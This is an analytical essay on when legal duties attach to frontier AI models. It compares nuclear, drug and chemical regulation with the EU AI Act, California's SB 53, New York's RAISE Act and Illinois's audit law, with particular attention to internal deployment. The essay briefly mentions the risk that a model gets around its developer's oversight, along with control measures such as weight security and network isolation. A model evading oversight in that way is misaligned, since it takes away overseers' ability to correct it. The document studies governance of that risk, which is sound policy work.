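Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, including how much heat the core will produce and how the reactor should respond if a pump fails. They can compare the results with tests and earlier plants. Developers can predict much less about a model's capabilities from its training plan. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies unexpected dangerous capabilities as one of the main difficulties in regulating frontier models. It suggests that regulators assume the next generation of leading models could be dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will be. This unpredictability is a reason to start some duties early, but it also means that regulators could not base an early approval on a forecast of the model's behaviour.

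The nuclear comparison works better for the building and the controls around a model than for the model itself. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on the NRC's rules for accident-prevention features. For AI, these features include keeping a system off outside networks and preventing theft of the weights. An inspector could check plans for them before training begins. Permission to train could then depend on security, and later permission to use the model could depend on tests of the model itself.

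Drugs are closer to models because the design of either reveals little about the harm it might do. Chemists cannot reliably tell from a formula whether a drug will harm people, so the FDA lets companies test it in stages. A developer could similarly give a model to a small group of staff, then to trusted partners and then to customers, collecting results from each stage before starting the next. The rule on amended protocols would also help with the small, unreported changes that worry Kwon and Casper, because a developer would have to amend its protocol before adding users or permissions, however little the model had changed.

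Drugs are an imperfect comparison because a trial's volunteers consent to the risk and bear most of it themselves, while an AI model can harm people who have never heard of the test. Laboratory work on a drug seldom endangers outsiders, so its exemption can be simple. An AI model may cause damage during training or evaluation, before anyone would consider it in use. The chemical exemption, which requires supervision and records, seems a better starting point for that stage. The EU AI Act also has research exemptions.

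### Approval for AI and the cost of waiting

Mark and Scher describe a system in which developers need approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access through an API. They cite the FDA's oversight of each stage of drug development and aircraft certification as precedents. They also want developers to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that release would be safe, before development begins. That seems too early for a full case, since there is no model to test. The developer could instead submit something more like a trial protocol, with the planned tests and the results that would make it stop.

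Kwon and Casper use the older regimes to show what AI rules lack. The NRC has inspectors inside nuclear plants, and the FDA sees trial protocols before the trials begin, so both can watch a product when its risks are least understood. AI rules mostly apply only once a model is released externally. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting duties, as well as licences for deploying models and possibly for developing them. Registration would be closer to the chemical notice, but without the compulsory wait, and it would be much cheaper.

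Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, argued against that proposal in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He said strict licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and that governments should regulate how people use models rather than how developers build them. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned that overregulation could stifle innovation. Economists have long made a similar complaint about drug regulation. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new US drugs fell by more than half after Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, though how much of the fall the law caused is disputed.

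Mark and Scher support approval but concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI and that the agencies would need new powers from Congress. Existing regimes already make exceptions under pressure. For example, the EPA now takes requests for priority review of new chemicals connected with certain data-centre projects.

How much delay a review causes depends on when it starts. A 30-day review that began with the first internal use of Mythos Preview would have ended before Anthropic's report in April, but a 90-day review would have run until late May. If the 90-day review had started with a notice before training, it would probably have ended before staff could use the model. But the regulator would have had only the plan to review, and would have needed a second review once there were test results.

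The government must also decide what happens if the reviewers are late. Under the FDA's rule, a study can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The agency acknowledged in the preamble to its 1987 rules, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin. Under the EPA's rule, the company must wait until the agency finishes its review. A new AI regulator with few experts would probably miss deadlines at first. The FDA's approach would then let some models go ahead without a proper review, while the EPA's would delay even safe models.

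## The EU AI Act: placing a model on the market

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, most of the duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when they place a model on the market, which they can do without a regulator's approval. The EU already used this trigger for toys, lifts and machinery. It works well for products that a factory finishes before anyone uses them, but a developer's staff may use an AI model for months before any customer does, and lawyers disagree about whether that use counts as placing the model on the market.

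### What the Blue Guide requires

The European Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, explains what it means to place a product on the market. A manufacturer or importer does this by making the product available in the Union for the first time, which means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity. The customer doesn't have to pay, so a loan or a gift can count. By the time the product is placed on the market, the manufacturer must have assessed its risks and finished the paperwork.

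An offer can be enough to make a product available. The guide even mentions advertising campaigns, which US patent courts would usually treat as mere marketing. But the product must already exist, so the Commission excludes any offer or agreement made before manufacture ends, such as a contract to make something to an agreed specification and deliver it later. Pfaff's contract of April 1981 was of this kind. It put his socket on sale under US patent law, but under the EU rule he could not have placed a socket on the market before July, when he had the first working ones.

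The guide includes some invented examples:

| Product | Events | Date of placing on the market |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine, already built in the US | A Dutch hospital buys it on 15 March 2019, and it reaches customs on 5 April | 15 March |
| Machine from a catalogue | An EU customer orders it on 1 April 2019, and a Chinese factory then builds it and ships it on 1 June | 1 June |
| Toy made in the EU | The manufacturer sends it to its own distribution branch on 20 October 2019 | 20 October |
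| Personal computers | An EU manufacturer supplies some of its own computers to its employees on 1 February 2019 | 1 February |

The catalogue machine is the closest parallel to the bank that signs a contract on 1 March for a model due in December. The contract alone would not place the model on the market. That would probably happen on the day the developer had finished the model and the bank could start using it. So no training plan, however detailed, can count as readiness under this trigger.

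It is harder to say when a developer has finished a model. The guide exempts pre-production units that a manufacturer hands over for testing or validation, because it treats them as still being manufactured. A developer could argue that a limited preview qualifies too, and this might work if the outside users do little except look for faults. The argument would be weak for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's partners received the model for real defensive security work.

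The guide also applies the rule to each unit. A toaster that leaves the factory after a new safety law takes effect must meet that law, even if the manufacturer has sold the same design for years. A hosted model has no separate units, since all customers use the same one. For ordinary products, a software update can create a new product if it changes the product's function in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, increases the risk, and reaches the market. However, the Commission treats a developer's changes to its own general-purpose model as part of one lifecycle, so a large upgrade doesn't count as a second placement. The EU therefore has to rely on duties that continue after the first placement.

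The Blue Guide is unclear about products that a company makes for itself. It says that making a product for one's own use is not placing it on the market, unless the particular law covers own use. Yet in the personal computer example, the manufacturer places the computers on the market by supplying them to its employees. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), a law firm's review of the new edition, pointed out that the two passages appear to conflict. A frontier developer that gives its staff a new model is doing much the same as the computer manufacturer.

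Some EU laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices, avoid this problem by adding a second trigger to market placement, called "putting into service". It normally applies when the end user first uses the product in the Union for its intended purpose. If an employer provides the product to its employees, their first use counts.

### The definitions in the AI Act

The AI Act uses both triggers but does not apply both to models. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as a user interface and access to tools. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the definitions:

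- **Placing on the market**, in Article 3(9), is "the first making available" of an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market.
- **Making available on the market**, in Article 3(10), is any supply of a system or model, paid or free, for distribution or use on the Union market, as long as it is part of a commercial activity.
- **Putting into service**, in Article 3(11), is supplying an AI system for its first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority.

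Only the definition of putting into service mentions the provider's own use, and it covers systems but not models. This matters because the strictest rules for frontier AI apply to providers of models. Once the duties apply, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, although some open-source models are exempt. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

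The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) two weeks before these duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under them, a provider can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compared the guidelines with the earlier draft, which did not always specify that access must be in the EU, whereas every example in the final version refers to the Union or European market. A US developer that releases a model at home but withholds it from the EU has therefore not yet placed it on the EU market.

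In its FAQ, the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A developer that keeps a model in-house but uses it to run customer service would probably meet this condition. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

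### Whether internal deployment counts

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has made the most detailed case that the Act covers internal deployment. Its *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a memorandum on the question, and Pistillo, who had already co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors*, makes largely the same argument. Both acknowledge that the question is still open. Unlike California's law, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal use.

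The argument begins with AI systems. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "putting into service AI systems" in the Union. The definition of an AI system does not depend on who uses it, and the provider decides its intended purpose, which can be internal work. If a developer builds a coding assistant around a new model and gives it to engineers in its Paris office, the developer has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. This part of the argument seems strong, because the words "for own use" would otherwise have little effect.

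The reference to the Union leaves a loophole, because a developer whose engineers all work in San Francisco has not put the system into service in Europe. Pistillo suggests that Article 2(1)(c) might still apply, since it covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union. An example would be research that an internal system produces in California and the developer's staff use in Europe. But a developer could keep both the system and its results away from staff in Europe, and regulators would struggle to check whether it had.

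The Act is harder to interpret for models. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put *systems* into service or place *models* on the market, but does not mention putting models into service. The natural conclusion is that a developer can use its own general-purpose model without triggering the duties for models. Article 3(63) supports this reading by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. So does Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, which says that the duties for models should apply once the models are on the market.

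Pistillo offers two answers, one of which is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Blue Guide defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and an EU deforestation regulation extends the phrase to goods used in a trader's own business. On this reading, a developer places a model on the market by making it available to its European staff for their work. But Pistillo concedes that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and would remove most of the difference between the two triggers.

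He relies more on another sentence in Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and then makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. To be useful to staff, a model needs at least an interface, and often access to code, tools and computing power, so nearly every useful internal deployment involves a system. The developer puts the system into service when its European staff start to use it, and the duties for the model begin then.

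Pistillo also gives a practical argument for this reasoning. If it is wrong, the Act could cover an internal system built around a narrow, less capable model but not one built around the company's best general-purpose model. He doubts that the EU meant to regulate the weaker system and leave out the more dangerous one.

### The case against

The main objection is that "placing on the market" normally suggests that a company has supplied something to somebody else. According to a European Commission paper on EU product law, the word "supply", like its French and German equivalents, implies some kind of transfer from the manufacturer to a distributor or end user, such as a sale, lease, gift or loan. An engineer who opens a new model at work has received nothing from the company in this sense.

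Company structure complicates the objection. The Blue Guide's test is an offer or agreement between two or more legal or natural persons. If the European engineers work for a subsidiary, the parent company is giving access to a separate legal person, so one could argue that a transfer has taken place. But it would be odd if a safety duty depended on whether a developer's Paris office was a branch or a subsidiary.

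A developer could also object that a recital cannot change what an article says. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let them override the text. Pistillo applies this rule to Recital 109, which could otherwise widen the exemption for scientific research. His opponents could apply it to Recital 97 and argue that Article 2(1)(a) deliberately omits putting models into service. He would reply that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means. That reply is reasonable, but a court could accept or reject it.

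The passage hardest to reconcile with Apollo's view is in Recital 97. It says that the duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote. He also cites the Commission's example of a model used for internal processes to support his broad reading, but omits its condition that the processes must be essential or affect rights.

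With that condition, the Commission's position seems to lie between the two sides. Only some internal uses trigger the duties for models, and which ones do depends largely on what "essential" means. A model that drafts staff meeting minutes is clearly not essential to anything the company sells. But a model that decides which job applicants in the EU get an interview affects people's rights, so the duties would apply whatever the company sells.

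Using a model to build its successor is the difficult case and the use that worries Apollo most. The successor is a future product, so the work is clearly connected with customers. But the developer could say that its engineers could have built the next model without help, as they had built earlier ones, and that the internal model only saved them time. This defence will weaken as models take over more of the research. By the time it fails, the developer may have relied on the model for months, and nobody will be able to identify the day it became essential.

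### The research exemptions

Two other exemptions might cover internal models. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". A developer might argue that this covers a model used only to help its researchers.

Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. A general-purpose model normally has several purposes, and under Recital 25, other AI systems remain covered even if people use them for research. The recital also treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish it from scientific research, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. In REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes testing a new production process in a pilot plant or at full scale.

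For AI, he suggests looking similarly at the scale and purpose of the work. His examples of scientific research include training a model with a deliberate flaw to study it, and training a small model so that researchers can trace how it computes its answers. Making better use of a company's chips, or improving the training process for its next product, would be product-oriented. An internal coding assistant that helps build the next commercial model would then fall outside the exemption. The US chemical exemption is broader because it also covers product development.

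Pistillo admits that the comparison with REACH has problems. A project can be enormous and still be scientific research, as the Large Hadron Collider is. Scientific research is also a broad category in EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. A project's purpose can be hard to determine too. Researchers may study a new learning method out of curiosity, and a year later the company may build its next product on the result.

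The wording "AI systems or AI models" creates a further loophole. A developer could build a system purely for scientific work around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system. Pistillo leaves open whether this would succeed.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, whereas Article 2(6) concerns work done with a model. Pistillo thinks Article 2(8) agrees with his view, because the exemption ends with the first deployment, internal or external. But the Act doesn't make clear how much of the planning, pre-training and post-training the exemption covers. It is also written as if use follows development. The two overlapped with Mythos Preview, so some work was both development and deployment.

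### The Code of Practice

If every duty began with market placement, a provider could train a dangerous model carelessly and start assessing it the day before launch. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to prevent this. Signing it is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that do not sign can use other adequate means. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign.

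The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before it goes on the market. Each company sets trigger points for running lighter evaluations, many of them automated. It can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, and can also account for new tools or extra computation per answer. A developer might test a checkpoint each time the training compute doubles, then again before staff get access. The fuller assessment comes before the model goes on the market.

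These intermediate tests give a company time to react to a worrying result during training. But the company chooses the trigger points itself. If it sets them far apart or omits internal deployment, it can miss an important change while still following its own plan.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if the company has judged the systemic risks acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. A signatory therefore needs a risk assessment before letting staff work with a model within the Code's scope, regardless of whether that counts as "placing on the market".

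The Commission has not fully explained how these early duties fit with a later trigger. The duties may become enforceable when the model is placed on the market, with the provider then having to show what it did during development. Other statements suggest that the duties start earlier. A provider can argue in its two-week notification about compute that the model doesn't have systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, which could be in the middle of training. Orrick notes that further clarification of duties during development was promised in the questions and answers published with the Code. It was to come from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

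### The framework and the model report

Signatories write two main documents for the AI Office. The safety framework describes in general how the company assesses its models and decides whether a risk is acceptable. The model report gives one model's evaluation results and the company's reasons for going ahead with it. The company can supply the framework before it has a model to sell, but the report is due when it places the model on the market.

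The AI Office would learn about risky internal uses of the model from the report, though often after those uses had begun. Under Measure 7.1, the company describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Under Measure 7.3, it gives a high-level description of how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including whether other AI systems will help.

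Measure 7.6 also requires the company to update the report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the company deliberately makes such a change and offers the changed model to customers, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before they receive it. A developer therefore can't avoid scrutiny by presenting a much stronger version as a small upgrade, even though its changes to its own model never count as creating a new one.

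A new model that only staff use has no placement date under the narrow reading of the Act. The AI Office would get the company's framework, which describes how the company generally tests for help with cyberattacks, and perhaps a notification that the model had passed the compute threshold. It would not get the model report, so it would not learn how this model performed, even if the company had run every test the Code calls for.

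For most models the gap is temporary. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. A report that arrives with the release is then about two months late for judging internal use. If a company never sells a model, no report arrives, even if the company relies on the model for years. A company that finds serious dangers in its tests has a good reason to keep the model in-house, so the models missing from the AI Office's files may include some of the most dangerous.

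Under Apollo's reading, the report would be due when European staff first used a system containing the model, which would close much of the gap. As with Mythos Preview, though, a report on that date could not include what staff discover in the first weeks of use. The company could add those findings later under the Code's provisions on updates.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties in full, including with fines. It is not clear that it has yet used this power over a model that a developer kept in-house. The legal question was still open when Pistillo wrote in May 2026, and a fine would give a developer a reason to bring that question to the Court of Justice.

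In such a case, a developer that had signed the Code would have to explain why it had promised to assess risks before using a model but was now arguing that the duties did not cover its own use. A developer that had not signed could argue more freely from the wording of the Act.

If the Commission adopted Apollo's reading, it would also have to address the transition rules. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If internal use counts as placement, a developer could claim the later deadline for a model that its European staff were using in July 2025, even if no customer saw it until the autumn. Apollo's reading would then delay the duties for that model by well over a year.

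## California and New York: making a model available to a third party

California's SB 53 has separate duties for outside access to a model and for use by the developer's own staff. Lawyers in the EU still disagree about whether staff use can start a developer's duties, but that question hardly arises under SB 53. New York will apply almost the same rules as California from 1 January 2027. A version of the New York law that the governor signed in December 2025 went further and counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment.

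### What starts each duty in SB 53

The key term in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, is "deploy". AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines it as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" so that the third party can use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

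Under this definition, releasing a model to a single outside user can be a deployment, whether or not the user pays. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview in California's sense when it gave the model to a few partners in April 2026, because the partners used it for real security work.

| Duty | Who has it | What starts it | Who receives the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | The public |
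| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Becoming a large developer | The public |
| Summarise assessments of risk from internal use | Large developers | The calendar, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Discovering the incident | Usually the same office |

A developer may publish the transparency report at the same time as the model. A smaller developer need only give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, as most large developers would do anyway. Neither has to wait for anyone to read the report before releasing the model, and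 the statute sets no level of risk above which a developer must hold the model back.

The duty to have a safety framework does not depend on a release. In the framework, the company must explain, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also follow its framework, so the commitments in it can make duties begin earlier. If a company writes that it will test every model before staff use it, skipping the test breaks the law. But the company chooses these commitments and can change them. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so the public may not learn that a company has dropped a test until weeks later.

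A large developer can replace the three-month schedule for its internal-risk summaries with another reasonable one if it tells the office in writing. The summaries must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which seems to require the company to pass on the assessments it makes but not to make any. Any duty to carry out assessments has to come from the company's own framework, so the company largely decides when to assess a model that only its staff use.

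A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it gives outsiders access to a substantially modified model. The statute does not define "substantially", but it requires the developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether a change is large enough. One developer might publish a report after every round of reinforcement learning, while another might do so only when it gives the model a new name. A developer does not have to publish a new report if only its staff use the modified version.

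Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish the basic report, but it faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

### How New York dropped "use"

New York lawmakers began with a broader definition. The New York State Senate's copy of the first text, from March 2025, defines "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to third parties. It exempts whatever is "reasonably necessary" for training, developing or evaluating the model. An amended text, also published by the Senate, keeps "use" but removes "reasonably necessary", which made the exemption easier to claim. The legislature passed a third version in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December.

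| Text | Own use counts as deployment | Annual outside audit | Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, March 2025 | Yes, unless reasonably necessary for training, developing or evaluating | Yes | Yes |
| Amended text, 2025 | Yes, except for training, developing or evaluating | Yes | Yes |
| Version signed in December 2025 | Yes, with the same exception | No | Yes |
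| Final version, signed in March 2026 | No | No | No |

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version signed in December, required a large developer to write and publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place before deploying a model. It also prohibited deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Since "deploy" included use, these rules would have applied before staff started ordinary work with a new model, even if the company never meant to sell it.

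The December text made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", and for evaluating "the frontier model or other frontier models". So staff could use a model to evaluate a different one without this counting as deployment, but the exception for development mentioned only the model itself. Using a new model to write training code for its successor would therefore probably have counted as deployment. This is the internal use that worries Apollo Research most.

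If that version had been in force in February 2026, and some of Anthropic's users had been in New York, the company would probably have needed a published protocol and safeguards by 24 February. It would also have had to decide before that date whether staff use of Mythos Preview created an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

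On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed changes to the RAISE Act that she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The changes brought several key definitions into line with California's. The amending act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the December article. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party, with California's exception for development and evaluation. The act also moves the start date from the ninetieth day after the bill became law to 1 January 2027.

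The final law still covers internal use, even though "use" was dropped. Large developers must address it in their frameworks and send regular summaries of their assessments, as in California. The December version would have required a company to meet certain conditions before its staff could use a model, and would have banned that use if the risk was unreasonable. The final law instead requires the company to describe its own process and report the results. It also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

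New York still differs from California in ways that matter for internal models. A developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state office agrees, and the office can make rules to implement the law. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened an online portal for these registrations, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

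Registration begins before release, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't have to mention any models unless the office asks for more. Kwon and Casper point out that the state will know which companies to watch but not what systems they run in-house or how capable those systems are. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is small for a firm with more than $500 million in revenue.

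New York's statute covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it applies to an unreleased model that staff use in a Manhattan office. A developer could avoid New York's rules for an in-house model by keeping it out of the state entirely. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers that make their models available in New York.

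### When internal use becomes "extensive"

Neither statute defines the phrase "use it extensively internally", which determines when a large developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards for an in-house model. A company that takes "extensively" to mean a large amount of use can therefore use a powerful model internally before doing the review. The phrase doesn't affect the regular summaries to the state, which cover any amount of internal use.

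Kwon and Casper suggest that the threshold might depend on how long or how heavily staff use the model, how far the company has integrated it into its systems, or how much people rely on its output. At a developer with 4,000 employees, for example, use might count as extensive once 400 of them have access. The company could find that date in its login records, and an auditor could check it. But five engineers can start hundreds of copies of a model that works on its own without reaching that threshold, and a company could avoid the review by stopping at 399 users.

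Access to company systems seems a better guide to danger. On this reading, use is extensive once the model can change production code, start training runs or read confidential data, even if only five people work with it. Most companies record these permissions, so it would usually be possible to establish the date. But if the model had no access to other systems, the company would never reach the threshold, even if all 4,000 employees asked the model for advice through an ordinary chat window.

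Reliance on the output is perhaps closest to what people mean by extensive use. A company relies on a model when its teams accept the model's work without checking all of it, or could no longer meet their deadlines without it. That is also when a flaw can do damage before anyone notices. But nobody could name the day this reliance began. A team may check every line of code in March and every tenth line in June without deciding to check less.

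That example also shows a problem with the word "decision". The statutes tie the review to a decision to use a model extensively, which implies that somebody senior approves this on a particular day. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came close to this. At a company where access spreads from team to team, there may be no such decision to trigger a review.

A regulator could avoid these arguments by setting a limit on inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers questions or carries out tasks. Kwon and Casper think a cumulative limit would be harder to game. It would also restrict how much a company could use a model before complying, and so reduce the model's exposure to theft. They concede that such a limit may not match the risk, since a model can answer a million harmless questions or do serious damage in one short session.

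New York's office could probably define "extensively" through its rules. California has no comparable process. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only for "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." For now, each company can write its own definition of "extensively" into its framework, and would then have to follow it. A sensible definition would start the review when the model gets access to important systems or reaches a set number of users, whichever comes first.

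### Three examples

Suppose each case involves a large developer that has sold earlier frontier models, so it already has a safety framework and sends regular summaries to the state. It has some staff in New York, and the year is 2027.

Suppose a bank pays a developer $200,000 for a three-month pilot of an unreleased model. The contract calls the pilot an evaluation. Three hundred of the bank's analysts use the model to draft credit reports and fill in a weekly form about its mistakes. If the pilot counts as a deployment, the developer must publish its transparency report by the day the analysts get access.

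The label in the contract should not decide whether this is deployment, because the exception depends on the "primary purpose" of the access. This appears to be deployment, because the analysts are doing their normal work with the model, the fee looks like a price, and the bank would presumably want the model even without the forms. It would be different if the bank gave ten specialists a list of tests and threw away the output.

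The developer could reasonably reply that the exception depends on why it made the model available, and that it wanted the analysts' reports of mistakes more than the money. A primary purpose need not be the only one, so the exception allows some commercial benefit. Unlike the FDA's rules for drug trials, it doesn't forbid or cap fees. A court might side with the developer if the feedback really did determine when and how it released the model.

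If the pilot does count as an evaluation, the bank's use isn't a deployment, so the developer owes no transparency report. The use isn't obviously "internal use" either, so the regular summaries may not cover it. The developer's framework and the duty to report incidents would still apply. The bank has no duties in either case, since both laws cover only companies that train frontier models.

If a developer signs a contract with a bank on 1 March, before training starts, and gives it access to the model on 1 December, the model could have counted as on sale by May under the patent rule. In California and New York, signing the contract does not start the duty to publish a transparency report, because there is no model yet for anyone to use. The report is due by 1 December, when the bank gets access. If the bank's security team gets the model in October to protect the bank's own network, the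 report is due in October.

The signature can still have legal consequences. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The wording does not limit this to published documents. A salesperson who told the bank in February that the company had tested its current models for help with cyberattacks, when it had not, might break the law months before any report was due.

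In the third case, all 4,000 employees use a model that the company never sells. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the model. It must still follow its framework, which includes reviewing the risks before "extensive use", however the company defines that term. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state and report any critical safety incident. The public sees none of the documents specific to this model, because both states exempt the summaries and incident reports from their public-records laws. Outsiders can read the company's general framework, and the state's anonymised annual totals may include any incident involving the model.

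Neither statute defines "third party", so it is unclear whether the term covers contractors. A freelance programmer who uses the model in the company's office is a separate legal person. On a literal reading, giving her access for ordinary work would be a deployment and would start the duty to publish. A court would more likely treat her as part of the company's own operations, because otherwise one temporary worker could turn internal use into a public release. If the company instead lets an outside firm use the model for the same work on the firm's own premises, the argument that this is a deployment is much stronger.

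### For and against waiting until release

Release has advantages as a trigger. The company chooses the date, the date is public, and a prosecutor need only compare it with the date on the report. Kwon and Casper, who criticise rules that concentrate on release, accept that outside use produces evidence regulators don't have to request, such as user complaints, tests by independent researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. By release, the developer also has test results to report.

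Waiting until release also puts little burden on research. Developers try many versions of a model, most of which never become products. If an engineer had to publish a report before trying a checkpoint on a new kind of task, she would probably try fewer of them. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this risk, as well as the companies' interest in keeping trade secrets. If a company had to publish a report on every internal model, competitors would learn what it was about to launch.

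They object that internal use affects what the company sells and when, because staff may use a model to design experiments and write code for the next one. By the time a transparency report comes out, outsiders have missed the chance to question those choices.

They also worry that if scrutiny begins at release, a company has a reason to keep its most capable systems in-house, where the rules are weakest. This seems a minor problem under the present laws, since having to publish a report, which the company can include in its system card, is unlikely to stop it from selling a profitable model. It would matter more if release triggered an expensive duty, such as a long review or a licence.

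The internal-use summaries address part of the criticism, and Kwon and Casper count the two state laws among the most explicit attempts to deal with internal deployment. But the state receives only a summary, without the test data behind it, and cannot independently check whether the company has described its systems accurately. Incident reports do not solve this problem, because they arrive only after something has gone wrong and the regulator has no record of normal operation to compare them with.

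Kwon and Casper argue that using a model in-house should start the same safety and security duties as selling a comparable one. They suggest the duties could begin when a company relies on the model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with weaker safeguards. They admit that regulators would again depend on what companies told them.

New York's December text came close to this idea, but its exception for developing a model would also have had an unclear boundary. A developer that adjusted a model's training in response to internal use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could truthfully say that staff use was part of development and therefore exempt. Including the word "use" would have made the rules apply weeks or months earlier for some models, but regulators would have had to argue about what counts as development instead of what counts as "extensive".

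### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, with an added requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit them every year.

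The Illinois bill borrows California's definition of "deploy" with a small change. In the engrossed text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the version one chamber had approved, the exception also covers access given mainly for "researching" the model. A developer could more easily fit the bank's pilot into that wording, for example by calling it a study of how analysts work with AI. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) notes that large developers must also send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use.

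The audits begin on 1 January 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a safety framework starts the same day, while the disclosure filing and the whistleblower rules apply from 2027. Both early New York texts included an annual outside audit, but New York dropped the idea before Illinois revived it.

An annual audit is hard to avoid because it falls due even if the company postpones a release or argues that its internal use is not yet extensive. The auditor must have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026), so an audit could cover a model that no customer has seen. An auditor could ask when staff first used the model, what permissions it had and whether the company did the review it promised in its framework.

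The disadvantage of an annual audit is delay. If staff start using a risky model a week after one audit ends, the next auditor may not look at it for almost a year, and by then the company may have replaced it. The audit can establish whether the company kept its promises, but it comes too late to stop the company from using a particular model. It also depends on good records, because an auditor who arrives in December has to reconstruct what a model could do in February.

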